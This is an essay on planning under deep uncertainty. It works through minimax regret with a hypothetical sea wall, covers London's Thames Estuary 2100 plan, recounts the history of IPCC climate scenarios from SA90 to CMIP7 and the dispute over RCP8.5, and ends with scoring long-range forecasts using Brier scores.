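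Finally, the analysts revise the policy and test it again. When Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, no fixed policy was robust, whether it continued the current course or made a crash effort. A policy that set ten-year environmental milestones and adjusted its measures every year to reach them, as long as the cost stayed below a limit, did better. RAND colleagues standing in for interest groups then invented surprises to try to make it fail. The test used one simple model of the world, and Lempert and colleagues presented it as a demonstration, not as advice to governments.

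### Three rules, three answers

A hypothetical city must choose between a low sea wall, a high one, and a low one with wide foundations that would allow it to be raised later. The table gives the net benefit of each over the century in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow rise in sea level | Moderate rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 (0) | 80 (0) | −20 (80) | 80 |
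| Raisable wall | 70 (30) | 75 (5) | 30 (30) | 30 |
| High wall | 45 (55) | 50 (30) | 60 (0) | 55 |

Suppose the city's engineers give the three futures probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The expected value of the low wall is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 − 0.1 × 20 = £80 million. The raisable wall is worth £68 million and the high wall £48.5 million, so the engineers choose the low wall.

The mayor doesn't trust the probabilities and uses minimax regret, a rule proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage that selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is the raisable wall. The treasury prefers satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting whatever is good enough. It requires a benefit of at least £40 million in every future, and only the high wall meets that requirement.

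The treasury's answer depends heavily on the threshold it chooses. At £30 million the raisable wall also passes, and at £50 million nothing does. Minimax regret has a stranger fault. Suppose someone proposes moving the whole district inland, which would be worth £10 million, £20 million and £120 million in the three futures. The best attainable result in the fast future is now £120 million, so the largest regret rises to £90 million for the raisable wall but only to £60 million for the high wall. The mayor would have to switch to the high wall because of an option she still rejects, although she has learned nothing new about the sea or the walls.

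Lempert and colleagues also report several faults that Savage found in his own rule. A very unlikely disaster can dominate the choice, an opinion counts the same however few people hold it, and participants can gain by lying about what they expect. For these reasons, they look for policies with small regret in most futures, report the exceptions, and let decision-makers judge which exceptions they can accept.

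### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Choosing the raisable wall leaves part of the decision until later. An adaptive pathway is a plan for such decisions, with several possible sequences of action and rules for switching between them. It needs a threshold, the point at which the present measure is no longer adequate, and signposts, measurable signs that the threshold is getting closer. The switching point has to come early enough for the next measure to be ready before the threshold is reached.

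A 2013 study of the Colorado River combined pathways with robust decision making. Analysts worked out the best package of water projects for each of many futures and proposed starting with the projects that appeared in most packages. Other projects would follow only if conditions made them necessary.

London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, adopted in 2012, is an early and well-documented case. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, has protected the city since 1982. Each closure delays ships and leaves less time for maintenance, so the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. As the sea rises, more tides would spill over the walls upstream if the gates stayed open, so the gates have to close more often. If the owners raise those walls, the gates can stay open on more tides and the barrier will reach its limit later.

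The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, covers ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and attitudes to flood risk. The agency checks them every five years and updates the plan every ten. It expects to change the dates by which the defences must reach their planned heights, but not the heights themselves.

The sea at Southend rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The share of flood defences in the required condition fell from 98.6 to 97.5 per cent in five years. The number of Thames Barrier closures showed no statistically significant increase. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter storms of 2013–14, but it closed more than five times in only eight of the years up to 2020.

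The agency completed its first full update in 2023. Its main changes appear in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

| Action | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

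In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the barrier or building another at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had become more similar, so the agency kept them all open.

On this evidence the plan has worked better than most long-term plans. Officials reviewed the data on schedule and brought two deadlines forward. But the count of closures, the most obvious signpost, had given no clear signal, and the agency was responding largely to a new forecast. In 2021 it expected to need the upstream work earlier because it had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of present spring tides.

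In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials now thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They told ministers that the gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build. If it took the full 30 years, the decision to build it would have to be made between 2020 and 2030, but the official deadline is 2040. The agency intends to reassess all the options by 2030, which would be just in time if the old barrier lasts until 2060.

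### Late signposts and convenient delays

The same officials reportedly expect 50 closures a year by 2035. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the barrier has closed more than 221 times since 1982, or about five times a year, so closures would have to increase roughly tenfold. The yearly count varies between almost none and 50, so it cannot give much warning of such a change. When the barrier first passed its limit in 2013–14, Carbon Brief reported that Boris Johnson, then London's mayor, was among those asking whether the flood plans were adequate. Many of that winter's closures were due to heavy rain swelling the river, and the number soon fell again.

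Planners need a forecast to use even a steady signpost. Suppose that a sea wall is safe until the sea has risen 30 centimetres and that replacing it takes 15 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, work has to start when the rise reaches 22.5 centimetres; at 10 millimetres a year, it has to start at 15 centimetres. If a council expects the slower rate and gets the faster one, it will start work after 22.5 years, the old wall will become unsafe after 30, and the new one will be finished after 37.5.

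The problem is much worse when a quantity grows exponentially. Suppose that a government wants a law in force before AI systems reach some level of ability, that the ability doubles every year, and that a law takes three years to pass. The government has to start work on the law when the ability is one-eighth of that level. If the ability doubles every six months, it has to start at one sixty-fourth, when the danger may look too remote to justify a law. Anyone who follows RAND's 2026 advice to set triggers for AI policy will face this problem. One remedy is to prepare the response early, for instance by passing a law that takes effect only when the trigger is reached. If that cut the delay to six months, the government in the faster case could wait until the ability reached half the level.

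Lempert and colleagues concede that decision-makers can "feign adaptivity" to put off hard choices or leave them to somebody else. The Thames plan's published deadlines give some protection against this because they make delays visible. Still, Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist quoted in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, would be more comfortable if the agency chose a new barrier before 2040. The present barrier came into use about three decades after the 1953 flood that prompted it.

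Money and ownership are further reasons to doubt that action will follow the signposts. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the entire plan will cost £16.2 billion up to 2100, less than the new figure for the barrier alone. Rosanes reports that nobody has settled how to pay for the barrier. The agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's fixed defences by number, or 39 per cent by length, and some of its staff reportedly doubt that it can get enough landowners to cooperate on raising the walls upstream. An adaptive plan is much more credible when the government has already decided who must act at each threshold and where the money will come from.

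### Choosing which futures to test

Robust decision making is supposed to work without agreed probabilities, but analysts may still rely on them when choosing which futures to consider. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures, since leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. They also suggest limits for deciding which futures to leave out, and at least one of these relies on a judgement of probability, that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4 per cent a year over the century.

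The range matters most when analysts count successes. Suppose a policy fails if the sea rises more than 1 metre. If the analysts spread their runs evenly between 0.2 and 1.2 metres, the policy succeeds in 80 per cent of them. If they extend the range to 2 metres, it succeeds in only 44 per cent. Anyone who treats those percentages as a measure of safety has in effect assumed that every rise in the range is equally likely. Scenario discovery is less sensitive to the choice of range, because the finding that the policy fails above 1 metre is the same in both cases. But the city still has to decide whether protection against a rise of more than 1 metre is worth paying for.

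The Environment Agency made such a decision for the Thames. It plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, the highest scenario in the official projections of 2018, because a flood in London would do so much damage. The sea would have to rise by an average of about 13 millimetres a year from 2018 to reach that figure, more than three times the recent rate. Researchers at the Met Office and the University of Bristol have since projected 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). They also considered a worst case of more than 15 metres by 2300. The agency's choice is cautious and seems sensible for a city of London's size, but it implies that a rise of 1.15 metres is likely enough to justify the cost of preparing for it.

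### The case for rough probabilities

Bayesians think that people should state their uncertainty as probabilities, however rough, and revise them as evidence arrives. Savage gave their best-known argument in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had assigned a probability to every future and were maximising the expected value of whatever they care about.

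The sea-wall table shows what it can cost to leave those probabilities unstated. If the slow and moderate futures keep their ratio of five to four while the chance of the fast one varies, the low wall has the highest expected value when that chance is below 27 per cent, the raisable wall between 27 and 45 per cent, and the high wall above 45 per cent. If the chance is really 5 per cent, the expected value of the treasury's high wall is about £38 million lower than that of the low one. It may be reasonable to pay that much to avoid a ruinous loss, but the treasury should know that it is doing so.

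Lempert and colleagues object to demanding probabilities at the start, not to using them at all. At that stage, dozens of uncertain quantities may affect one another, and hardly anyone has a considered opinion about their joint odds. People who disagree about the forecast may also never get to discussing the policy. Lempert and colleagues would rather first identify the few uncertainties that affect the choice, then ask how far the odds would have to move to change it.

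The two sides can often agree at that point. If the city's experts put the chance of a fast rise anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent, the raisable wall's expected value is always within about £5 million of the best choice's, while the low wall's can be £18 million below it and the high wall's £19 million. This comparison uses the experts' probabilities without requiring them to agree on one. If all their estimates were below 20 per cent, however, the low wall would have the highest expected value whichever expert was right, and choosing the raisable wall as the "robust" option would need some other justification.

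The Environment Agency already uses both approaches. Tide records at Southend go back more than a century, and the agency can use historical data to estimate the height of a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. The barrier protects central London to that standard. No comparable record exists for the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, so the agency tests its plan against a range of scenarios for long-term sea level rise.

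## Climate scenarios from the first IPCC report to 2026

London's flood planners prepare for a sea-level rise of 1.15 metres, a figure that comes from a scenario called RCP8.5, in which the world burns more and more coal until 2100. Thousands of studies had relied on emissions on that scale, which the researchers who design scenarios for climate models judged implausible in April 2026.

The temperature in 2100 depends heavily on how much greenhouse gas people emit before then, which researchers cannot predict from physics. They therefore write several scenarios of future emissions and run climate models on each. The IPCC, which reviews climate research for governments, has used four generations of these scenarios and will use a fifth in its next report.

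| Set | Who made it | Scenarios | What the next set tried to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 (1990) | Modellers working for the IPCC | 4, two of them with climate policies | No high-emission future and little regional detail |
| IS92 (1992) | An IPCC team | 6, none with new climate policies | Numbers without a developed account of how society changes |
| SRES (2000) | An IPCC team led by Nebojša Nakićenović | 40 in four families, with six used as illustrations | No climate policies, and a long wait before climate modellers could start |
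| RCPs (2011) and SSPs (2017) | Research groups outside the IPCC | 4 emission pathways, then 5 social pathways | Old starting data and a top end that no longer looked plausible |
| CMIP7 (2026) | An international steering committee of scientists | 7 | |

The first IPCC report, published in 1990, called one of its scenarios "business as usual". Participants at IPCC sessions criticised the label, and the IPCC dropped it in 1991. The IPCC also told modellers to leave new climate policies out of the next two sets of scenarios, IS92 and SRES, so any low-emission future in them had to have another cause, such as cheap clean technology.

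The SRES team sorted its storylines along two axes, economic versus environmental priorities and global versus regional development, as a company's planners might. For the family with rapid global growth, it wrote one version that relied on fossil fuels and another that moved away from them. The fossil-fuel version had some of the highest emissions in the set and the other had some of the lowest, so economic growth alone did not determine emissions.

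### How the models produce emissions

Most of these numbers come from large integrated assessment models, which cover energy, land use, the economy and the climate. Unlike World3, these models divide the world into regions and include prices. The modeller enters assumptions about population, income, the cost of each technology and policies such as a carbon tax. The model estimates how much heat, transport, electricity and food people will want, usually calculates the cheapest way to supply them, and then adds up the emissions. If the scenario has to meet a climate target, the model searches for a carbon price high enough to achieve it.

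Yoichi Kaya's formula shows what drives the result:

CO₂ = population × (income / population) × (energy / income) × (CO₂ / energy)

The middle terms cancel, so the formula is always true. It is useful because it splits an argument about emissions into four smaller ones. In rounded figures close to today's, 8 billion people earn an average of $20,000 a year, use 3.75 megajoules of energy per dollar and emit 0.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megajoule. The product is 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

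The table applies three invented sets of yearly growth rates to that figure. In each one, population grows by 0.3 per cent a year.

| Income per person | Energy per dollar | CO₂ per unit of energy | Emissions after 10 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5% | −1.5% | −0.3% | 36 billion tonnes | 35 billion tonnes |
| +1.5% | −1.0% | no change | 39 billion tonnes | 65 billion tonnes |
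| +2.5% | −1.0% | no change | 43 billion tonnes | 135 billion tonnes |

All of these rates look reasonable, but the last row ends with almost four times the emissions of the first. After ten years, emissions in the different rows are still fairly close, so the rows are hard to tell apart using recent data, as with the runs of World3.

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) asked the modelling teams to ignore the damage that climate change does to farming, energy use and economic growth, because other researchers add that damage later and would otherwise count it twice. As a result, the economy in the hottest scenario develops as if the climate had not changed. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements of plausibility depend on this assumption, most of all for the high scenarios.

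### The matrix of societies and forcing levels

Until 2007, climate modellers had to wait for economists and energy modellers to write the scenarios, and people studying floods or harvests had to wait for the climate modellers. According to Gavin Schmidt's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), researchers then split up the task to save time. They picked four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) that spanned the published scenarios, so that climate modellers could start at once, and postponed the stories about how society might develop.

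The number in an RCP's name is its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy that human activity adds to the Earth's balance, in watts per square metre. The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) followed in 2017. A name such as SSP5-8.5 joins the fifth social pathway to a forcing of 8.5 watts. Climate modellers ran eight combinations:

| Social pathway | Forcing levels |
|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | 1.9 and 2.6 |
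| SSP2, middle of the road | 4.5 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | 7.0 |
| SSP4, inequality | 3.4 and 6.0 |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | 3.4 and 8.5 |

The matrix separates the effect of a hotter climate from the effect of a poorer or more divided society. A researcher can take the floods that a climate model produces at 4.5 watts per square metre and estimate how many people they would harm in the rich world of SSP5 and in the divided world of SSP3. The estimates may differ greatly even though the rainfall is the same. Some combinations are missing because the models could not produce them. For example, they could not reach the lowest forcing levels in SSP3, where countries hardly cooperate. This result depends on the models' assumptions and doesn't prove that a divided world could never cut its emissions.

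### Past ranges and actual emissions

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared the first four generations of scenarios with actual emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2018, close to the middle scenarios of each set. Emissions stayed within the ranges of IS92, SRES and the SSPs but exceeded the SA90 range after 2000. The highest SA90 scenario was still close, with growth of 1.7 per cent a year from 1985 to 2020, compared with actual growth of 1.8 per cent.

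Emissions growth varied widely around the average. It was about 0.6 per cent a year from 1992 to 1998, 2.6 per cent from 1999 to 2012 and 0.8 per cent from 2013 to 2018. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues warned that emissions were growing faster than in most of the fossil-heavy SRES scenarios, and in 2013 some researchers wondered whether even the top of the RCP range was too low. By 2020 the common complaint was that the top of the range was too high. Both groups of critics had extrapolated from the previous few years, which scenarios are supposed to help people avoid.

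The good global fit also depended on errors that cancelled out. IS92 and SRES underestimated emissions growth outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, and overestimated growth within it. IS92 expected non-fossil energy to grow by 2.8 to 4.9 per cent a year, but between 1990 and 2017 it grew by only 1.7 per cent a year, the same rate as fossil energy.

Staying within a wide range for 15 or 30 years is not a hard test for a scenario that runs for a century. The comparison was also partly a self-assessment, because its co-authors included Detlef van Vuuren, who led work on the RCPs, and Rob Swart, who edited SRES. But Pedersen and colleagues published the regional misses as well as the global success, and anyone can check the public data behind their main finding.

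### The quarrel over probabilities

The SRES team declined to say that any of its scenarios was more likely than another. In 2001 the IPCC combined them with several climate models and projected between 1.4 and 5.8 °C of warming from 1990 to 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, complained in *Nature* that policymakers could not tell whether 5.8 °C was a remote possibility or as likely as 1.4 °C. He argued that if the experts did not estimate the odds, less qualified people would.

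The risk of high warming depends heavily on how likely each emission path is. Suppose warming has an 80 per cent chance of passing 3 °C on a high path and a 20 per cent chance on a low one. If the two paths are equally likely, the overall chance is 50 per cent. If the high path has only a 10 per cent chance, the overall chance is 26 per cent.

Nakićenović and his colleague Arnulf Grübler replied that probability in the natural sciences relies on repeated measurements, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. They argued that future emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, so assigning probabilities would have made experts' guesses seem more precise than they were. In the same year, however, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the SRES scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 per cent chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9 °C.

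The scenario makers still publish no probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge recent attempts to estimate them but say the necessary judgements "are not widely shared across the community". However, they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest of their seven scenarios less likely than the rest. They therefore use probabilities without stating them, and a reader cannot tell whether "non-negligible" means one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

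Schneider's side of the argument looks stronger after what happened to RCP8.5. Grübler and Nakićenović also had a point, since experts asked for probabilities in 2010, after a decade of soaring coal use, would probably have overestimated the chance of very high emissions. But the experts could have revised a published estimate as the evidence changed.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In RCP8.5, the highest of the four pathways, the world of 2100 has about 12 billion people, emits three times as much carbon dioxide as in the early 2000s and uses around five times as much coal. The IPCC's 2013 report estimated that this would cause 4.3 °C of warming by the last two decades of the century. The pathway's designers placed it near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, so about nine in ten of those scenarios had lower emissions. This percentile is a ranking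 and not a probability, but it shows that RCP8.5 was never typical of those scenarios.

Many researchers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Climate models use only the gases from a scenario, so the scientists had little reason to check its coal assumptions. The label also seemed plausible because, when RCP8.5 appeared in 2011, global emissions had risen by 30 per cent in a decade and coal use by nearly half.

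In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, at the University of British Columbia, challenged the coal assumptions in RCP8.5. The scenario assumed that factories would turn coal into motor fuel once oil ran short, but Ritchie and Dowlatabadi doubted that the world had enough recoverable coal. They called such a return to coal "exceptionally unlikely", according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. Ritchie and the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. then documented how widely researchers had used the scenario as a likely future. Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, compares this to using an excellent weather forecast for Mars to plan a picnic.

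The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters agreed with much of this. In *Nature* in 2020 they asked colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Others defended the scenario. One group pointed out that total emissions since 2005 had stayed close to RCP8.5, but as the Kaya table shows, it is hard to tell scenarios apart from 15 years of totals. In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the description of RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway without climate policies "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*). But RCP8.5 is one of many possible baselines without climate policies, and an unusually high one.

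Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, makes a better defence of high scenarios. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. The IPCC also wanted to describe a world 4 °C warmer, whenever it might arrive, and in practice only SSP5-8.5 had enough runs reaching that level to average. In a comment on Schmidt's post, Pielke replied that he had always accepted exploratory uses of extreme scenarios. Schmidt concedes that banks and consultants treated some scenarios as predictions, and that people planning for climate change often assumed a particular pathway was the most likely.

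The two sides therefore disagree less about the science than their tone suggests. A study that used RCP8.5 to estimate wheat losses at 4 °C of warming is still informative, but it was misleading if it presented those losses as what farmers should expect in 2090 without new policies.

The emissions behind London's figure of 1.15 metres now look implausible, but the sea could rise as far with lower emissions if ice melts faster than in the models. Schmidt cites a 2020 comparison in which every ice-sheet model simulated slower melting in Greenland than satellites had observed, even under RCP8.5. Planners can therefore keep the figure as a worst case, but they now need to justify it by the possibility of faster melting rather than by high emissions.

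### The 2026 revision

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues described seven scenarios for CMIP7, the seventh phase of a project in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The set drops baselines without any climate policy and starts from the policies of 2025, which governments might keep, strengthen or abandon. The table gives Hausfather's estimates from *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), based on the final data released on 1 September.

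| Scenario | Main assumption | Net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then deep cuts | 2,566 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then a gradual decline | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
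| Low | Warming probably stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then very large removal of CO₂ | 384 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |

The paper calls the old highest emissions implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. In 2100 the High scenario emits 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. Its total emissions are half as large, and its warming is 3.3 °C instead of about 4.7 °C. The highest scenarios in the three previous IPCC reports all produced between 4.6 and 4.9 °C of warming when run through the same climate model.

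Even in the new High scenario, the world burns more fossil fuel than companies could profitably extract from known reserves at today's prices. Van Vuuren and colleagues reply that the amount is well within estimates of all the fuel in the ground, and that higher prices or better technology could make more of it profitable to extract. That is possible, but the same kind of argument once supported RCP8.5.

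The researchers revised the numbers during the year. The April paper used stylised pathways as placeholders and gave warming in 2100 of about 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C across the set. In July, Pielke (2026) reported in *The Retreat Continues* that the final version cut fossil carbon dioxide emissions up to 2100 by about a fifth, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes in High and from 3,098 to 2,528 billion in Medium. The temperature estimates hardly changed. Hausfather and colleagues had put High at about 3.3 °C in May, and the September estimate was the same. Fossil carbon dioxide is only one of the causes of warming, and all these temperatures come from a simple climate model. Runs of the full models began in 2026.

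The lower end of the range moved up because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the most ambitious older scenarios had assumed. In the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8 °C around mid-century and then declines. High temperatures remain possible even without extreme emissions, since the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimate. If policies stay as they were in 2025, Hausfather finds about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 and a 25 per cent chance by 2150.

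### Did the paper also reject SSP3-7.0?

Pielke writes that CMIP7 found three scenarios implausible: RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0. Including SSP3-7.0 matters because many researchers had switched to it as a less extreme high scenario. But when Van Vuuren and colleagues make their judgement, they refer to high emission levels "quantified by SSP5-8.5" and do not mention SSP3-7.0. The magazine Eos also reported that the judgement applied to SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor, RCP8.5.

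Pielke's reading is a reasonable inference. The designers wanted High to be "as high as plausible", and its total emissions are only about three-quarters of those in SSP3-7.0, which therefore lies above their ceiling. But they warn that the future could fall outside their range, and they kept the social story of SSP3, with its rival blocs and trade barriers, as the basis for High. The new set has no scenario with emissions as high as SSP3-7.0, but the paper did not declare SSP3-7.0 implausible.

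### Progress or correction?

People who welcomed the lower numbers disagreed about what had caused them. Chris Smith, who co-wrote the paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that the world had since made it implausible. Van Vuuren told them that it had never been a likely outcome. Both can be true, because an unlikely future can become even less likely, but Smith's account implies much more progress than Van Vuuren's.

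Hausfather and colleagues estimated how much technology and policy had lowered projected warming. Warming in RCP8.5 was about 1.7 °C higher than in the new Medium scenario, which they then put at 2.8 °C. But the average scenario without climate policy had led to only about 3.5 °C, so they credited technology and policy with about 0.7 °C and attributed the other 1 °C to RCP8.5 being unrepresentative of such scenarios. They stressed that nobody can know what would have happened without these changes. Their average may also understate the progress slightly, because some of its scenarios were written after clean energy had become cheaper. Even so, 0.7 °C is a far better estimate of the progress than 1.7 °C, and still a large achievement.

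On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that it does not produce or own the scenarios. The scientists who designed them work under the World Climate Research Programme, a separate body. Trump also treated a conditional projection as a failed forecast.

His allies had been attacking RCP8.5 for years. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 plan, called for the US environmental regulator to stop using it. A White House order of May 2025 cited its use as an example of misleading science, and correctly noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. After the April paper, the Competitive Enterprise Institute blamed the scenario in its *RCP8.5* article for "numerous costly climate-themed regulations". To support that claim, the institute would need to show that a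 given regulation fails its cost test at 3 °C of warming, not only that one scenario was too high. Hausfather and colleagues point out that an administration rolling back climate policy is helping to bring about the conditions of the High scenario.

Scientists would have been less exposed to this attack if they had corrected the label earlier. Updating the scenarios is also slow. The SSPs started from data that ended in 2015, and the last climate model runs based on them finished around 2020. Schmidt thinks researchers could update the pathways every year with enough funding.

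### Carbon removal and the targets it made possible

Low scenarios raise the opposite concern, that they have made ambitious targets look easier to meet than they are. Most of them rely on carbon dioxide removal. Its main forms are planting trees, burning plants for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide, and extracting the gas directly from the air.

Carbon removal is attractive in a model because warming depends mainly on total net emissions. Suppose the world can emit another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before it misses a target. At the present rate of 40 billion tonnes a year, it would reach that limit in 25 years. If the modeller assumes that machines and forests will later remove 600 billion tonnes, the world can emit 1,600 billion tonnes first, which would take 40 years at the same rate.

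Discounting strengthens the effect. A model that minimises total cost usually counts a future cost as smaller than the same cost today. If removing a tonne in 2080 costs $200 and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the model counts that as about $14 in 2026, so it would put off a cut that costs $20 now. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the future cost counts as about $69, and the model would make the cut now. Readers can therefore mistake the effect of the chosen discount rate for a finding about technology.

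Critics argue that such pathways shaped the policy they were meant to inform. About 100 of the 116 scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 report that gave a good chance of staying below 2 °C relied on large-scale carbon dioxide removal, which hardly existed at the time. A year later, the Paris Agreement set the aim of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century. In 2016 Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on removal a gamble whose losers would be the poor and the young. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the politics of science, argued that by including removal in its pathways, the IPCC helped make it a normal part of climate policy before anyone had publicly debated it. On this view, the scenarios allowed politicians to adopt a demanding target without immediately making the cuts it would otherwise require.

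The claim that carbon removal made ambitious targets easier to adopt is well supported. Without it, most models would have shown 2 °C to be out of reach or enormously expensive, and governments would have found it harder to adopt that limit, let alone 1.5 °C. It is harder to show that assuming future removal led governments to cut emissions less. They had been delaying for two decades before the models included much removal, and many would probably have delayed anyway. A weaker target might also have led to weaker policies. Modellers can fairly say that governments asked them what it would take to meet the targets, and that removal was part of the answer.

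The new scenarios still make the assumption, though it is easier to see. Hausfather calculates that even Very Low removes 655 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150, and Low-to-Negative removes 2,360 billion, about 60 years of present emissions. Low-to-Negative would require storing about 1,750 billion tonnes underground, more than the 1,460 billion that a 2025 study considered prudent. High-to-Low and Low would each require storing about 800 billion tonnes, which is within that limit, but the storage industry would have to handle a greater mass than the oil industry moves today.

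The extensions beyond 2100 could mislead people in the same way. In estimates from a simple climate model, High-to-Low, Medium-to-Low and Low all probably settle at about 1.5 °C by 2300. A commenter on Schmidt's post worried that the public would conclude that action before 2070 makes no difference. But the three scenarios peak at very different temperatures, and later cooling would not bring back a lost species or quickly rebuild an ice sheet. Their convergence also depends on people in the 2100s paying to remove carbon that earlier generations emitted.

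## Long-range forecasts checked against outcomes, 2002 to 2026

Climate modellers still publish their scenarios without probabilities, which makes the scenarios very hard to score. Forecasts with a date or a probability are easier to score, and since 2002 researchers have checked several large sets of them, some made more than thirty years earlier, against outcomes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

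Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70 per cent" on a hundred occasions, about seventy of the events should follow. The Brier score measures the error of a single forecast:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. For example, a 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

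A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be much use. Suppose that two of ten countries will have a revolution. Anna gives each country a 20 per cent chance, so her average squared error is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Ben gives 50 per cent to four countries, including the two that have revolutions, and zero to the other six, so his is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help a foreign ministry decide where to send more diplomats.

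### Technology forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Eight judges with scientific and industrial experience rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016). Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of the items passed.

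Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that responsible people could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected about that share of the list to come true. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations with chances of up to 83 per cent, so they presumably put the items on the main list above that. If they gave each item 90 per cent, their average Brier score was:

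0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

That is far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Even if a "great likelihood" meant as little as 65 per cent, which Muehlhauser allows is possible, they would have scored 0.29.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50 per cent. The judges gave their best ratings to items such as cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to arrive, and most lists of that kind will do well in a field that advances quickly, so the results don't prove that they understood computing better than medicine.

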